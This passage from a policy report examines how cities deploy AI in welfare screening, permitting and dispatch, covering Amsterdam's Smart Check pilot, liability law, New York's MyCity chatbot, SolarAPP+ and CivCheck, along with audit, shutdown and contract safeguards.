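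Openresearch.amsterdam published a more favorable summary of the project, reporting that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that they did, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two.

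Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. A second silent run, on new applications, might have revealed both problems before the reweighted model affected anyone.

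Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. The council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The decision was defensible, but no sample can provide certainty, so a city should decide beforehand how large a gap between groups it will accept, and on which measure.

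Some critics thought the pilot should never have started. In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, called for an end to the project because it considered the system disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, objected that councilors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, complained instead that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose bias it had just measured. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias but postponed it several times. The comparison with caseworkers was one of the project's most useful results, and the city could have acted on it without any algorithm.

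### Logs, registers and outside audits

Auditors can reconstruct an agent's decision only if the city has kept everything that determined it. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) lists the model version, instructions, available tools, approval policy and release details. A permit desk should keep these, along with the application as it stood on the day of the decision and the record the desk already uses to write its notices.

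Someone also has to read the logs, and at the invented desk a reviewer could check blocked actions and failed lookups each morning. Ruth Hagen, the accountable official, would read the monthly sample results, complaints and error rates for each group. She would also write an incident report whenever a wrong decision took effect, the agent went outside its grant or someone switched it off. The report should include when the fault began, whom it affected and what the city did for them. The start date determines how much work staff must redo. A fault that began three weeks earlier could affect 270 decisions, which would cost $10,800 to recheck.

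Public registers seldom contain this kind of information. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists Smart Check, under the title *Researchworthiness*, as "out of use". The entry still describes the model as fairer and more accurate than staff and omits the pilot results, despite an edit in September 2025. New York's list of 86 tools relies on the agencies' own reports. A more useful entry would give the latest error rates, the number of incidents, and the date and reason for any suspension.

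Amsterdam handled outside scrutiny better. It gave Lighthouse Reports the model's code, ran the newsroom's tests on private data and returned only totals, which protected applicants' privacy. But Lighthouse Reports had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data. A city should keep a fixed copy of its test files and of every model version it can store. Its auditor should choose the sample and report to the council, not to the department that runs the agent. The auditor can also look for disadvantaged groups that nobody thought to list. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an "unsupervised" bias detection tool for this purpose.

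### Switching the agent off

Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. If a reviewer stops it by mistake, the city loses some staff time, but a faulty agent left running at the invented desk makes 18 more decisions every working day. The invented grant lets three people disable the agent's login. The desk could let every reviewer disable it and let only the building official restore it, after reading the incident report. Like the desk's other limits, the switch has to work outside the model.

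Staff who take over the unfinished cases should start from the original documents, not the agent's notes. Applicants keep their place in line, and the city tells them about any delay. Legal deadlines continue to run, so the cases closest to a deadline come first. Permits the agent has already issued stay valid until someone reviews them. Staff should first review those issued since the fault began, and call owners who may be about to build. The city can't simply cancel the permits, because it may owe the owners notice and a chance to respond.

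A city will hesitate to switch off an agent it no longer trusts if it has too few staff to take over the agent's cases. The agent's 18 daily cases would take staff 12 hours. Suppose the desk has kept only one full-time reviewer, who already spends four hours a day on escalated cases. If the city switches off the agent, she can decide only six of the 18 cases in her remaining time, and after four weeks 240 applicants are waiting.

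Before putting the agent into full use, the desk therefore needs written manual procedures, working accounts for its staff, and an agreement with a neighboring city or retired reviewers who can help at short notice. It can test these by switching the agent off for one unannounced day each quarter. Deciding that day's 18 cases by hand costs $720. If a reviewer has forgotten how to do a task such as looking up a lot line, they will find out when only 18 people are waiting for decisions.

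## Who answers when the agent is wrong

Suppose the agent at the permit desk misreads two drawings. Dana Reyes wants an eight-foot fence, but the agent reads the eight as a five and approves it. She builds the fence, a neighbor complains, and the city makes her cut it down to six feet, which costs her $2,000. Sam Whitlock wants a five-foot fence, but the agent reads the five as an eight. The permit system holds his application, and Lena Ortiz, the plan reviewer, refuses it without checking the drawing. He wins his appeal after a delay that costs him $300.

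Ruth Hagen, the accountable official, has to explain and correct both mistakes, but she probably won't have to pay for them. The International Building Code shields employees from personal liability for work they do in good faith. Under federal law, an official is generally immune unless she violated a clearly established right, which is how the last supervisors in the MiDAS case escaped liability.

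The building department is usually part of the city, not a separate body that Reyes could sue. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Policy Template* (2025), a model policy for public agencies, makes departments responsible for following the policy, the privacy officer for overseeing data practices, and the attorney's office for advice. When duties are divided this way, each office can plausibly blame another, so residents need Ms. Hagen's name.

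The vendor has a contract with the city but not with Reyes, and the model's developer may not have a contract with the city or Reyes. She could sue both companies for negligence, but many state courts don't let people recover purely financial losses from a company they never dealt with. *AI Systems as State Actors* (Crawford and Schultz, 2019) found that legal scholars had paid little attention to vendors' liability when governments use their tools unlawfully, while governments were telling courts that "we cannot be responsible for something we don't understand". The paper proposes that courts hold these vendors to the constitution when their systems directly influence government decisions. The proposal fits a company whose software sets benefit amounts better than one that supplies a general-purpose model for reading drawings.

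### When a mistake is the city's policy

A person can sue a city for violating their constitutional rights under section 1983, a federal civil rights law. The leading case, *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), concerned a New York City rule that forced pregnant employees to take unpaid leave. Wells explains in *The Role of Fault in § 1983 Municipal Liability* that the Supreme Court rejected the ordinary rule that employers are liable for their employees' wrongs. A city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the injury, but it can't claim the good-faith immunity that protects officials.

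Neither fence owner has a strong claim of this kind. Reyes mainly complains of a careless approval, and Whitlock's appeal probably gave him all the process the constitution requires. An agent that cut rent benefits without notice would be a more serious case.

*City of St. Louis v. Praprotnik* (1988) deals with who makes a city's policy. An architect who had successfully appealed a suspension said his supervisors had retaliated by transferring him, and the city later laid him off. The Supreme Court threw out his verdict against the city. According to the main opinion, a city's policy on a matter is made by the officials who have final authority over it under state law, and his supervisors lacked that authority. When a subordinate has to follow a policy someone else made, the city's act is that policy rather than the subordinate's departures from it. The opinion added that a city can't avoid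 liability by delegating the policymaking itself.

An agent's written rules fit this test easily. If the responsible officials approve rules that require the agent to cut benefits without notice, those rules are city policy. If the rules require notice and the agent skips it, the city will argue that the agent departed from policy, as a careless clerk might.

An error the agent makes regularly is closer to a result of the city's own choices than a clerk's lapse would be, because the city chose the agent, wrote its instructions and tested it. A city that knows about the error and leaves the agent running may also have turned it into a custom. In cases about poorly trained employees, the Supreme Court asks whether the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights, and a plaintiff could argue that using a poorly tested agent shows the same indifference. The replay results would then be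 important evidence. This gives a city worried about liability a reason to test less, but having no results would also be hard to defend.

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) supports part of this argument. It contends that the goals and tradeoffs built into a machine-learning system amount to policy, even when the government treats the system as a routine purchase. The paper is about administrative procedure, so a court applying *Monell* could define policy more narrowly.

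No court appears to have settled the point for an AI agent. In a pending Florida lawsuit over facial recognition, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) uses a related theory, alleging that the Jacksonville sheriff is the final policymaker for the technology's use and quality control. If courts accept that, whoever approves an agent's error rate may be making policy for the city.

Other courts may reach the opposite conclusion. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticized a ruling in which the majority reasoned that official policy can only be what the law authorizes. On that view, a city could argue that an agent's unlawful permit refusals were not its policy, because state law required the permits. *Monell* claims already have low success rates, according to *Standalone Municipal Liability*, which quotes Justice Breyer's complaint that the doctrine is "neither readily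 understandable nor easy to apply".

### Immunity under state law

Reyes would more likely sue for negligence in state court, where the rules vary widely. Many states protect a city's discretionary acts so that judges and juries don't second-guess choices such as how many inspectors to hire. These states often give less protection to ministerial acts.

In *Morris v. County of Marin* (1977), a county had issued a builder a permit without getting the proof of workers' compensation insurance that state law required. A worker was hurt, and the builder had no insurance. The California Supreme Court let the worker sue the county because the county had no discretion to skip the check. Such claims are harder to win in Washington, where the state's supreme court held in *Taylor v. Stevens County* (1988) that a local government generally owes its duty to enforce building codes to the public at large,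 not to an individual buyer or owner.

The permit decisions that are safest to automate may also have the least immunity, because the law distinguishes between discretionary and ministerial acts. The council's choice to use an agent is probably discretionary and protected, but checking a fence against a six-foot limit is ministerial. Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, argues that tests of this kind need re-examination as tax authorities move to digital systems.

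Another gap is that many state laws make a city liable for its employees' negligence, but software is not an employee. Reyes's lawyer would have to find a person who was careless, such as the official who launched the agent without testing it on hand-drawn plans. If state law allows, a city could spare residents this search by passing an ordinance that treats the agent's acts as the accountable official's.

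### Relying on what the agent said

Reyes might argue that the city approved her fence and should have to honor the approval. That argument has worked against a private company. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying his tickets. The airline said elsewhere on its website that it did not give the discount after travel.

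In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 including interest and fees.

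The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer. A permit applicant has a different relationship with a city, and American courts seldom hold governments to statements their employees had no power to make. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the city had approved a 31-story building after a mistake about where a 19-story limit applied. New York's highest court let the city revoke the permit for the upper floors, and the top 12 eventually came down. Two years later, the US Supreme Court ruled against a retired Navy welder who had lost six months of disability payments after following outdated official advice about how much he could earn.

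The usual justification is that a clerk's mistake should not override the law. Reyes's neighbor, who did nothing wrong, is also entitled to have the six-foot limit enforced. Some state courts make exceptions for owners who built in good faith, particularly if the rule was unclear, but the limit on Reyes's fence was clear. The International Building Code also provides that a permit does not authorize a violation of the code. Reyes will probably have to pay the $2,000.

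### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to help business owners find the rules that applied to them. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that when journalists tested it in 2024, it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and businesses that they could refuse cash, both of which were illegal. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

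The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the city's small-business commissioner, on the Air Canada case. "That can't happen to government," he said, because the city could not risk losing people's trust even once. But a business that lost money by following the chatbot would have had a weaker claim against the city than Moffatt had against the airline. The city could not have excused the business from state or federal wage law.

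The city kept the chatbot online, improved some answers and seemed to narrow the questions it would take. THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the page's revised warning called the chatbot "a beta product" and advised users to double-check its answers and not treat them as legal advice. This made shop owners responsible for checking the answers, which the Canadian tribunal thought unreasonable to expect of airline passengers.

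The problems continued into 2025. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot could refuse a question about business trash and then answer the identical question in detail. The technology office claimed more than 95 percent accuracy, but the auditors calculated that the rate for August 2025 was between 84.8 and 92.7 percent of all the questions people had asked. Of the 70 users who rated an answer that July and August, 50 were dissatisfied, though people who leave ratings may not be typical.

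In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and by February 4 the city had taken it down as a budget cut. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes how Mamdani cited its $500,000 cost as a symbol of waste under his predecessor. The cost was about 0.004 percent of the $12 billion budget gap he had to close.

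### Protecting people who relied on the answer

For *Automating Federal Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) interviewed federal officials about tools that give the public legal guidance, such as the tax agency's question-and-answer system. Some officials believed that nobody relied on the tools, although the tools answered millions of questions. One said the content could never be inaccurate. Blank and Osofsky warn that a taxpayer who follows such a tool may owe the unpaid tax and a penalty for taking the position it recommended.

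Under one proposal, people who rely on answers from an agency's tool would get one of two levels of protection. If the tool gives everyone the same answer, that answer would bind the agency unless it conflicts with the law. Answers that depend on facts the user enters would not be binding, because people could enter false facts to get the answer they want. In both cases, reasonable reliance would be a defense against penalties. An AI agent blurs the two categories, since it may word the same general rule differently for each resident who asks.

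In *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, recommends giving users a dated record of their conversation with an automated guidance tool. It asks agencies only to consider accepting good-faith reliance on the tool's guidance as a defense, but says they should announce prominently whether they do.

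A defense against penalties would spare Reyes a fine but not the cost of cutting down her fence. The city could pay that cost whenever the applicant's drawing was honest. If the agent approved 1,000 plain fences a year and got 1 percent wrong, paying $2,000 for each mistake would cost $20,000, half of the $40,000 the city saved on reviews. Without those payments, about ten residents a year would bear a cost of a system that saves everyone else money.

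### What the vendor contract settles

The city may be able to recover some of that $20,000 from the vendor, depending on the contract.

| Term | What the permit desk should ask for |
|---|---|
| Access to records | The full record of the agent's actions, in a form staff can search without the vendor's help |
| Audit rights | Permission for the city's auditor to test the agent and publish the results |
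| Model changes | Written notice, time to rerun the replay, and the right to refuse the new version |
| Indemnity | Payment for losses from the agent's errors, including the city's legal costs |
| Insurance | Proof that the vendor's policy covers AI errors, renewed every year |
| Exit | The city's records and instructions in a usable format, and help during the handover |

Indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, is often worth less than it seems. Vendors commonly cap it at a year's fees and exclude losses caused by the customer's own instructions. Suppose the fence agent costs $30,000 a year and an update leads to 100 wrong approvals, with losses of $200,000. Under that cap, the city would bear at least $170,000. To collect even the $30,000, it would have to prove that the update caused the errors, which it can't do without the records.

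Insurance may not fill the gap. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, effective January 2026. But these policies mostly cover injuries and property damage, so Whitlock's $300 would fall under a separate policy for officials' errors. The city should ask its insurer or risk pool in writing about both policies.

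The city also has to enforce its contracts. New York paid a planning contractor $2.5 million for MyCity, but the New York City Comptroller found no evidence that the city had received the roadmap, detailed project plans or cost estimates it was owed. The technology office replied that it had held its vendors accountable. Leaving a contract can also be slow and expensive. The Federation of American Scientists reports that government AI contracts collected by EPIC, a privacy group, lasted seven years on average. Michigan signed a $47 million contract for MiDAS, then replaced the program with one projected to cost about $78 million over ten years. A permit desk would do better with a renewable one-year contract.

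### What the council should see, and who gets the blame

Before the launch, the council should vote on the error rate it will accept and on who pays for the errors. After the launch, it needs regular reports on claims, compensation, changes to the agent's rules or model, and the hours reviewers had for each case. Error rates should come with the raw counts, because New York's dispute over the 95 percent figure was partly about which denominator to use.

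Without these figures, the council may hear only that Lena Ortiz signed a bad refusal. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that others make the important choices before the reviewer is involved, when they set the system's goals and authorize its use. Residents then complain to elected officials about priorities set long before.

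An error can also end with no one held responsible. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* describes the case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent more than five months in jail after facial recognition software linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. The police admitted "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's AI tools. The software's maker said officers must corroborate a match independently. Vagle calls this use of technology an "accountability sink".

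Santoro's argument applies better to a system that balances traffic, energy and policing across a whole city than to a fence permit. Ortiz could have caught the error by looking at one page, and if she had 40 minutes for the case, she deserves some of the blame. But if a hiring freeze had left her with 30 cases a day, or 16 minutes each, the incident report should record who approved that workload, and that person should be the one to explain it to the council.

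## Applying the steps to permits

The fence agent is invented, but software called SolarAPP+ already issues permits for rooftop solar panels without a plan reviewer. It applies fixed rules to answers that contractors type in, so it is not an AI agent. NREL, a federal energy laboratory, developed it with the solar industry and building-safety organizations and launched it in July 2021. A nonprofit foundation took it over in December 2024 (Dalecki, Cook and colleagues, 2025, *Final Technical Report*).

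### How SolarAPP+ issues a permit

A grant of authority for an AI agent needs a list of eligible projects as exact as the one for SolarAPP+. *SolarAPP PV Eligibility* (2025) limits SolarAPP+ to new solar panels on the roof of an existing house or townhome of no more than three stories. A licensed contractor must do the work, and the roof can't have wood shingles. The panels must be in the California Energy Commission's database of approved equipment and, with their hardware, weigh no more than four pounds per square foot. All other projects, including panels on the ground or on apartment buildings, go through the city's ordinary process.

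The contractor answers a standard set of questions about the equipment, the site and the method of installation. According to SolarAPP+'s *How is compliance checked by the portal during the permitting process?*, the software looks up the equipment, runs the calculations that the building and electrical codes require, and rejects anything incomplete or inconsistent. The contractor can correct and resubmit a rejected design. Once the design passes, the contractor pays and gets a permit immediately. In cities with their own permit software, the contractor uploads the approved plans and that software issues the permit.

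The contractor also receives a checklist for the inspector. SolarAPP+ doesn't require a site plan, so it can't check whether the panels leave the clear roof paths that firefighters need. SolarAPP+'s *How is the location of the solar system identified* says the contractor attests that the work will follow the codes, and the inspector checks it on site. City staff do this inspection before anyone switches the system on.

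A person therefore still examines every project, but looks at the finished work instead of the plans. An inspector can see what the contractor built, but by then the owner has already paid for it.

### What the SolarAPP+ figures show

In 2024, contractors submitted 37,393 permits through SolarAPP+, according to NLR's *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026). By the end of that year, 264 local permitting authorities had adopted the system or were piloting it. The median SolarAPP+ project passed inspection 12 business days sooner than the median project that went through the ordinary permitting process.

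NLR also estimates that the system saved about 18,400 hours of staff time, or roughly half an hour per permit. The estimates in this series are not direct measurements. For 2023, *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)* (Cook, Akar and colleagues, 2024) multiplied the number of permits and revisions by the 25 to 60 minutes that cities said a manual review takes, which gave a range of 9,080 to 21,790 hours.

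Faster permits would not be worthwhile if more of the installations were faulty. The laboratory's reviews compare the share of projects that failed at least one inspection. NREL's two reviews cover 2021 and 2022, and the review by Cook and colleagues covers 2023.

| Year | Places with data | SolarAPP+ projects that failed | Other projects that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 17% | 27% |
| 2022 | 12 | 17% | 24% |
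| 2023, panels without batteries | 11 | 35% | 29% |
| 2023, the same without Phoenix | 10 | 23% | 26% |

Phoenix had more SolarAPP+ permits than anywhere else in 2023, so leaving it out removes the most important case. Its failures may have a local cause, but a city about to adopt the system should find out what caused them.

The better results in the other rows don't prove that the software helped, because contractors choose whether to use it. Those who do may be experienced firms that install the same equipment every week. Projects with unusual roofs or equipment have to go through the ordinary process, so the comparison group includes more of the hard jobs. SolarAPP+ projects could therefore fail less often even if the software made no difference. The laboratory acknowledges that its comparisons don't control for such differences. A city could get a better answer by comparing the same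 contractors' projects before and after it adopted the system.

Inspection failures are also a weak measure of whether a permit should have been issued. In 2023, 78 percent of the failures with a known cause involved poor workmanship, which a plan reviewer could not have prevented either. About 17 percent involved an installation that didn't match the approved plan or a checklist that was missing from the site. Replaying old applications, including some with designs that break the code, would test the permit decision more directly.

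More than 70 of the 97 authorities that had fully adopted the system by the end of 2023 did so in the last months of that year, largely because California had begun to require automatic solar permits. That requirement settled whether those cities could delegate the decision. Adoption was still slow, with a median of 505 days from first contact to a pilot. Common obstacles were old permit software, payment systems and conflicts with local codes.

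### Does any city let AI issue permits?

No city appears to let an AI agent issue a building permit without a human decision. Bakersfield, California, may come closest. In early 2025 it introduced an instant permitting platform from Symbium, which Lorinc, in *Western City* magazine, presents as an early case of AI-based permitting. But the platform began with rooftop solar, where fixed rules can settle the answer without a language model. The city's development director said that the platform replaces a staff review of 30 minutes to an hour, and that "there's no human error." The software could still contain a wrong rule, however, and would then apply it to every house.

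Elsewhere, city officials want AI to find problems in applications and people to make the final decision, according to *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (Sequeira, Stateline, August 2026). Louisville and a small group of builders are testing a tool that flags missing information. *How Toronto is using Clariti's AI to speed up building permit approvals* (Nichols, 2026) describes a similar use in Toronto. Everett, Washington, is expanding its pilot (*Everett expands AI tech test to speed housing permits*, Seattle DJC). More cities will probably follow, because a new federal housing law provides $200 million a year for local efforts to speed up permitting.

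### Honolulu's results

Honolulu and Toronto both use CivCheck, a tool that applicants run on their plans before submitting them. AI turns the plans into structured data, and fixed rules then check the data. The same split between AI and fixed rules would suit the fence desk. In Honolulu, CivCheck only screens plans and doesn't issue permits.

The city introduced CivCheck in December 2025. The planning department published its early results in *DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck*.

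| Average per permit | With CivCheck (19 permits) | Without it (17 permits) |
|---|---|---|
| Review cycles | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Days in review | 32.5 | 73 |
| Corrections | 7.7 | 23.5 |

A review cycle is one round in which staff examine the plans, send back corrections and wait for a new version. Cutting two cycles would be a large improvement, but comparing 19 permits with 17 provides very little evidence. A few difficult houses in either group could change the averages substantially.

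The groups may also have differed from the start. CivCheck was voluntary at the time, so careful applicants may have been more likely to try it. More than 50 applications had used it, but only 19 had comparable data. If the others were still in review, the average would leave out the slowest cases. A fair comparison would also count the days applicants spent correcting their plans in CivCheck before they submitted them.

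Honolulu had also launched a new permit system, HNL Build, which staff disliked almost unanimously in an anonymous survey. Sequeira cites a review by the news outlet Honolulu Civil Beat, which found that the median wait for a new building permit still fell to 2.5 months between August and April, down 40 percent from the same months a year earlier. Too few permits went through CivCheck for the tool to explain much of that drop.

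### Why coverage matters as much as accuracy

The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes a more careful test of CivCheck, run between March and October 2025. One part covered completeness, meaning whether an application contains the required documents and details. The company ran 29 old applications through 34 checks, and staff compared the results with their own earlier reviews. CivCheck found 48 of the 55 errors it was set up to look for, or 87 percent.

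But staff had found 90 errors in those applications. CivCheck had no checks for the other 35, so it caught only 53 percent of the total. The share of errors a tool catches is its coverage (the share it looks for) multiplied by its accuracy on those errors. In Seattle, that was 61 percent times 87 percent.

Suppose the hypothetical permit desk receives 100 deck applications with two errors each and can buy one of two tools. Suppose also that each tool misses errors at random. All these figures are invented.

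| | Narrow tool | Broad tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors it looks for | 80 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Share of those it catches | 95% | 85% |
| Errors caught | 76 | 153 |
| Applications with no errors left | 14 | 59 |

The narrow tool is more accurate, but 86 of its 100 applications still go back to the applicant, because a single remaining error causes another round. In Seattle, each round takes about a month.

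The city's own projections follow the same pattern. Applications took a median of 54.5 days to pass the completeness stage. The 34 checks in the test would cut that to 29 days, and a check for every requirement would cut it to eight. Seattle assumed that applicants would fix every error the tool found, and nobody has yet seen these savings in practice.

Time savings would be smaller in the next stage, where staff check the design against the codes. The median there would fall from 161 days to 146 if CivCheck removed one zoning review and one structural review, or to 117 if it removed a whole round. About six teams review each project at the same time and the applicant has to wait for the slowest, so speeding up zoning doesn't help an owner whose drainage review takes longer.

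For this design stage, Seattle reviewers did their normal review of 57 applications before looking at CivCheck's answers, which is a good way to avoid automation bias. They agreed with 91.7 percent of 1,262 answers. In 6.4 percent, CivCheck passed something the reviewer wanted corrected, and in 1.9 percent it flagged something the reviewer approved.

Those percentages make CivCheck look better at finding faults than it may be. Most features of a typical plan are fine, so a tool that passed everything would also match reviewers' decisions most of the time. CivCheck missed about 81 corrections. If reviewers had required 200 in total (a hypothetical figure), it would have missed about 40 percent of them. A city buying such a tool should ask what share of necessary corrections it catches.

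The City of Seattle recommended a larger, voluntary pilot to check only whether applications are complete. It also found that some of its own requirements, such as which documents each project needs, were too unclear to turn into checks. Clarifying them would help applicants even if the city never bought the software.

### Denver's contract and Lancaster's agents

Denver made a larger commitment in March 2026, when its council voted 10–1 for a five-year, $4.6 million CivCheck contract, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver approves $4.6 million AI-powered permit review contract*. Staff accepted about 37 percent of applications on the first attempt, and the city wants to raise that to 80 percent.

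Flor Alvidrez voted against the contract. She cited reports of AI systems making mistakes when they interpret complex rules, and had heard from local architects that current tools might not handle Denver's codes and unusual sites. Robert Peek of the permitting office replied that the city would start small and add modules over time. Another member, Sarah Parady, worried that the money could have paid for staff, and asked for an evaluation after a year.

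The price is easier to judge per application. Denver receives close to 1,000 a month, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver City Council to consider AI permit platform, affordable housing* (2026), so the contract costs about $77 for each one. If the city reached its target on the first day, 430 more applications a month would succeed on the first attempt, at about $178 each. At the invented desk's rate of $1 a minute, $178 would pay for about three hours of review. The contract could be worth it if a failed first attempt usually costs the city and the applicant more than $178.

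Staff could also reach 80 percent by becoming less strict. Parady's evaluation should therefore include the errors that inspectors find later. PYMNTS reports in *AI Tackles the Paperwork Problem Blocking America’s Housing Permits* that the tool has since gone into use and that people still evaluate the final plans. Denver's planning department cut 59 budgeted positions for 2026, leaving 251. Alvidrez's concern becomes more serious if fewer reviewers are available to catch what the tool misses.

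Lancaster, a California city of about 170,000 people, announced in September 2025 that it would use AI agents from a company called Labrynth. In *California city to use agentic AI to streamline permitting*, Quinlan describes a plan for the agents to screen applications, flag missing parts and guide applicants through fixing them. Even this plan did not begin with agents issuing permits. More than a year later, neither the city nor the company appears to have published figures on how well it works.

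Labrynth previously sold its software to contractors, according to Construction Dive, and the product can generate permit applications. If a contractor and a city both use it, the same misunderstanding of a rule could appear in both the application and the check. The city should test the agents on applications prepared by other software or by a person.

### When a pre-check is compulsory

Since September 1, 2026, Honolulu has rejected applications for most small residential projects if the applicant hasn't used CivCheck. The rule covers new construction, additions and alterations of one- and two-family homes, according to the planning department's *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1*. Fences, solar panels and commercial projects are exempt. An applicant uploads plans, addresses the issues CivCheck identifies, and receives an ID number to enter in the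 permit application.

There is a good case for this. Incomplete applications take up staff time and make everyone else in the queue wait longer. Dawn Takeuchi Apuna, the department's director, says applicants account for at least half of the back-and-forth. Delay also affects housing supply. Sequeira cites a study of Los Angeles apartment projects, which estimated that approving them 25 percent faster could have raised the rate of housing production by almost 24 percent. Honolulu's rule covers much smaller projects, so the effect there could be quite different.

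The department stresses that CivCheck doesn't replace its official review, which is true of approvals because staff still sign every permit. But a compulsory check also controls which applications reach staff. If it wrongly flags a plan and the owner can't clear the flag, she gets neither a permit nor a refusal. Without a refusal, she may have nothing to appeal, and the city may never send her reasons.

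Seattle's test suggests how often this might happen. Its 1.9 percent rate of needless flags amounts to about 24 flags in 57 applications. In the completeness test, CivCheck also requested a land survey in four cases where staff had waived it. One site had steep slopes, which normally require a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement. If the check had been compulsory with no exceptions, that owner might have had to pay for a survey that the city's experts considered unnecessary.

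Cyrus Symoom, co-chief executive of Clariti, the company that owns CivCheck, told Sequeira that the tool isn't meant to replace human decisions and that it is up to the planner to catch mistakes. The planner can catch a bad plan that the tool passes, but she can't correct a needless flag on an application that never reaches her.

The burden will also vary between applicants. Honolulu recommends that a design professional handle the submission, which is easy for a builder but expensive for someone adding a bedroom. Seattle's report notes that some places pass part of the cost of such tools on to applicants, and suggests that Seattle could charge for each use after the first several. A needless flag could then cost the applicant money. People who give up during the pre-check drop out of the statistics, which improves the average review time.

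A pre-check can hide delay in another way. Denver promises to decide within 180 days of receiving an application, and may refund up to $10,000 if it is late. Weeks spent getting an application through the pre-check would not count toward the 180 days unless the city started counting at the first upload.

Los Angeles avoided most of these problems by making its tool optional while testing it, according to the Los Angeles Mayor's Office. A city that wants a compulsory check should still let applicants submit a plan with an unresolved flag and a sentence explaining why they disagree, and have a named employee answer within a few days. The department should also publish the checks, count how often staff overrule each one, and contact a sample of people who started an application but never submitted it. Honolulu's announcement includes no procedure for disputing a flag. If the city treats the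 flag as final, it is in effect letting software refuse applications, and the council should vote on whether to allow that.

### Which permits suit which use

SolarAPP+ works partly because the contractor types in the facts, so there is no drawing to misread. A city should therefore improve its forms before it buys an agent. The fence desk could ask owners for the fence's height and its distance to the lot line, then apply fixed rules to the answers. An agent would still be useful for checking that the drawing matches the form, because homeowners are less reliable than licensed contractors, who could lose their licenses.

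Inspection is the other strength of SolarAPP+. Suppose, using invented figures, that an inspector visited each fence site before construction, caught 80 percent of the wrong approvals, and reduced the cost of those from $2,000 to $200. The average wrong approval would then cost $560. By the formula for escalation, a $40 review that catches every error would be worthwhile only above an error rate of about 7 percent, up from 2 percent. But if each visit cost $20, inspecting 1,000 fences would cost $20,000 and, at a 1 percent error rate, save only $14,400. This example suggests relying on inspections the city already carries out, as it does for solar panels, rather than adding new ones just to support an agent.

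The table applies this and the six sorting questions to common permits. It assumes that the law allows the delegation and that the agent has passed its tests.

| Permit | What the agent should do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Water-heater replacement | Approve alone | Fixed rules, facts in city records, and an inspection afterwards |
| Standard rooftop solar | Nothing, because fixed-rule software can approve it | The contractor supplies structured data |
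| Plain back-yard fence | Approve alone, and pass doubtful cases to staff | One or two measurements settle it, and neighbors often notice errors |
| Deck, addition or new house | Recommend corrections | Many rules interact, and some errors are dangerous |
| Pool fence | Recommend corrections, but never approval | A rare mistake could kill a child |
| Demolition | Prepare the file | Nobody can undo it |
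| Fence in a historic district | Prepare the file | Staff or a board must judge whether it suits the street |
| Late-night bar or zoning variance | Prepare the file | The law asks for the judgment of a commission or board |

For decks and houses, the agent should give the reviewer a list of possible faults with the page where each appears, and a list of the rules it didn't check. It should not add an overall "pass", because that would encourage automation bias.

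## Applying the steps to emergency and non-emergency dispatch

A dispatch center, which takes calls for help and sends police, fire crews and ambulances, usually has to act before it knows much, whereas a permit desk that can't read a drawing can leave the application until a reviewer is free. Most of the AI agents in dispatch centers so far answer the non-emergency line, where people report towed cars and barking dogs, but some of those callers turn out to need an ambulance.

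### From the call to the response

First, a call-taker has to answer. California's benchmark is to answer 90 percent of 911 calls within 15 seconds. San Francisco met it in October 2025 for the first time since January 2022, according to the City of San Francisco. In a surge, urgent and trivial calls wait in the same queue, according to a fact sheet from NTIA, a federal telecommunications agency.

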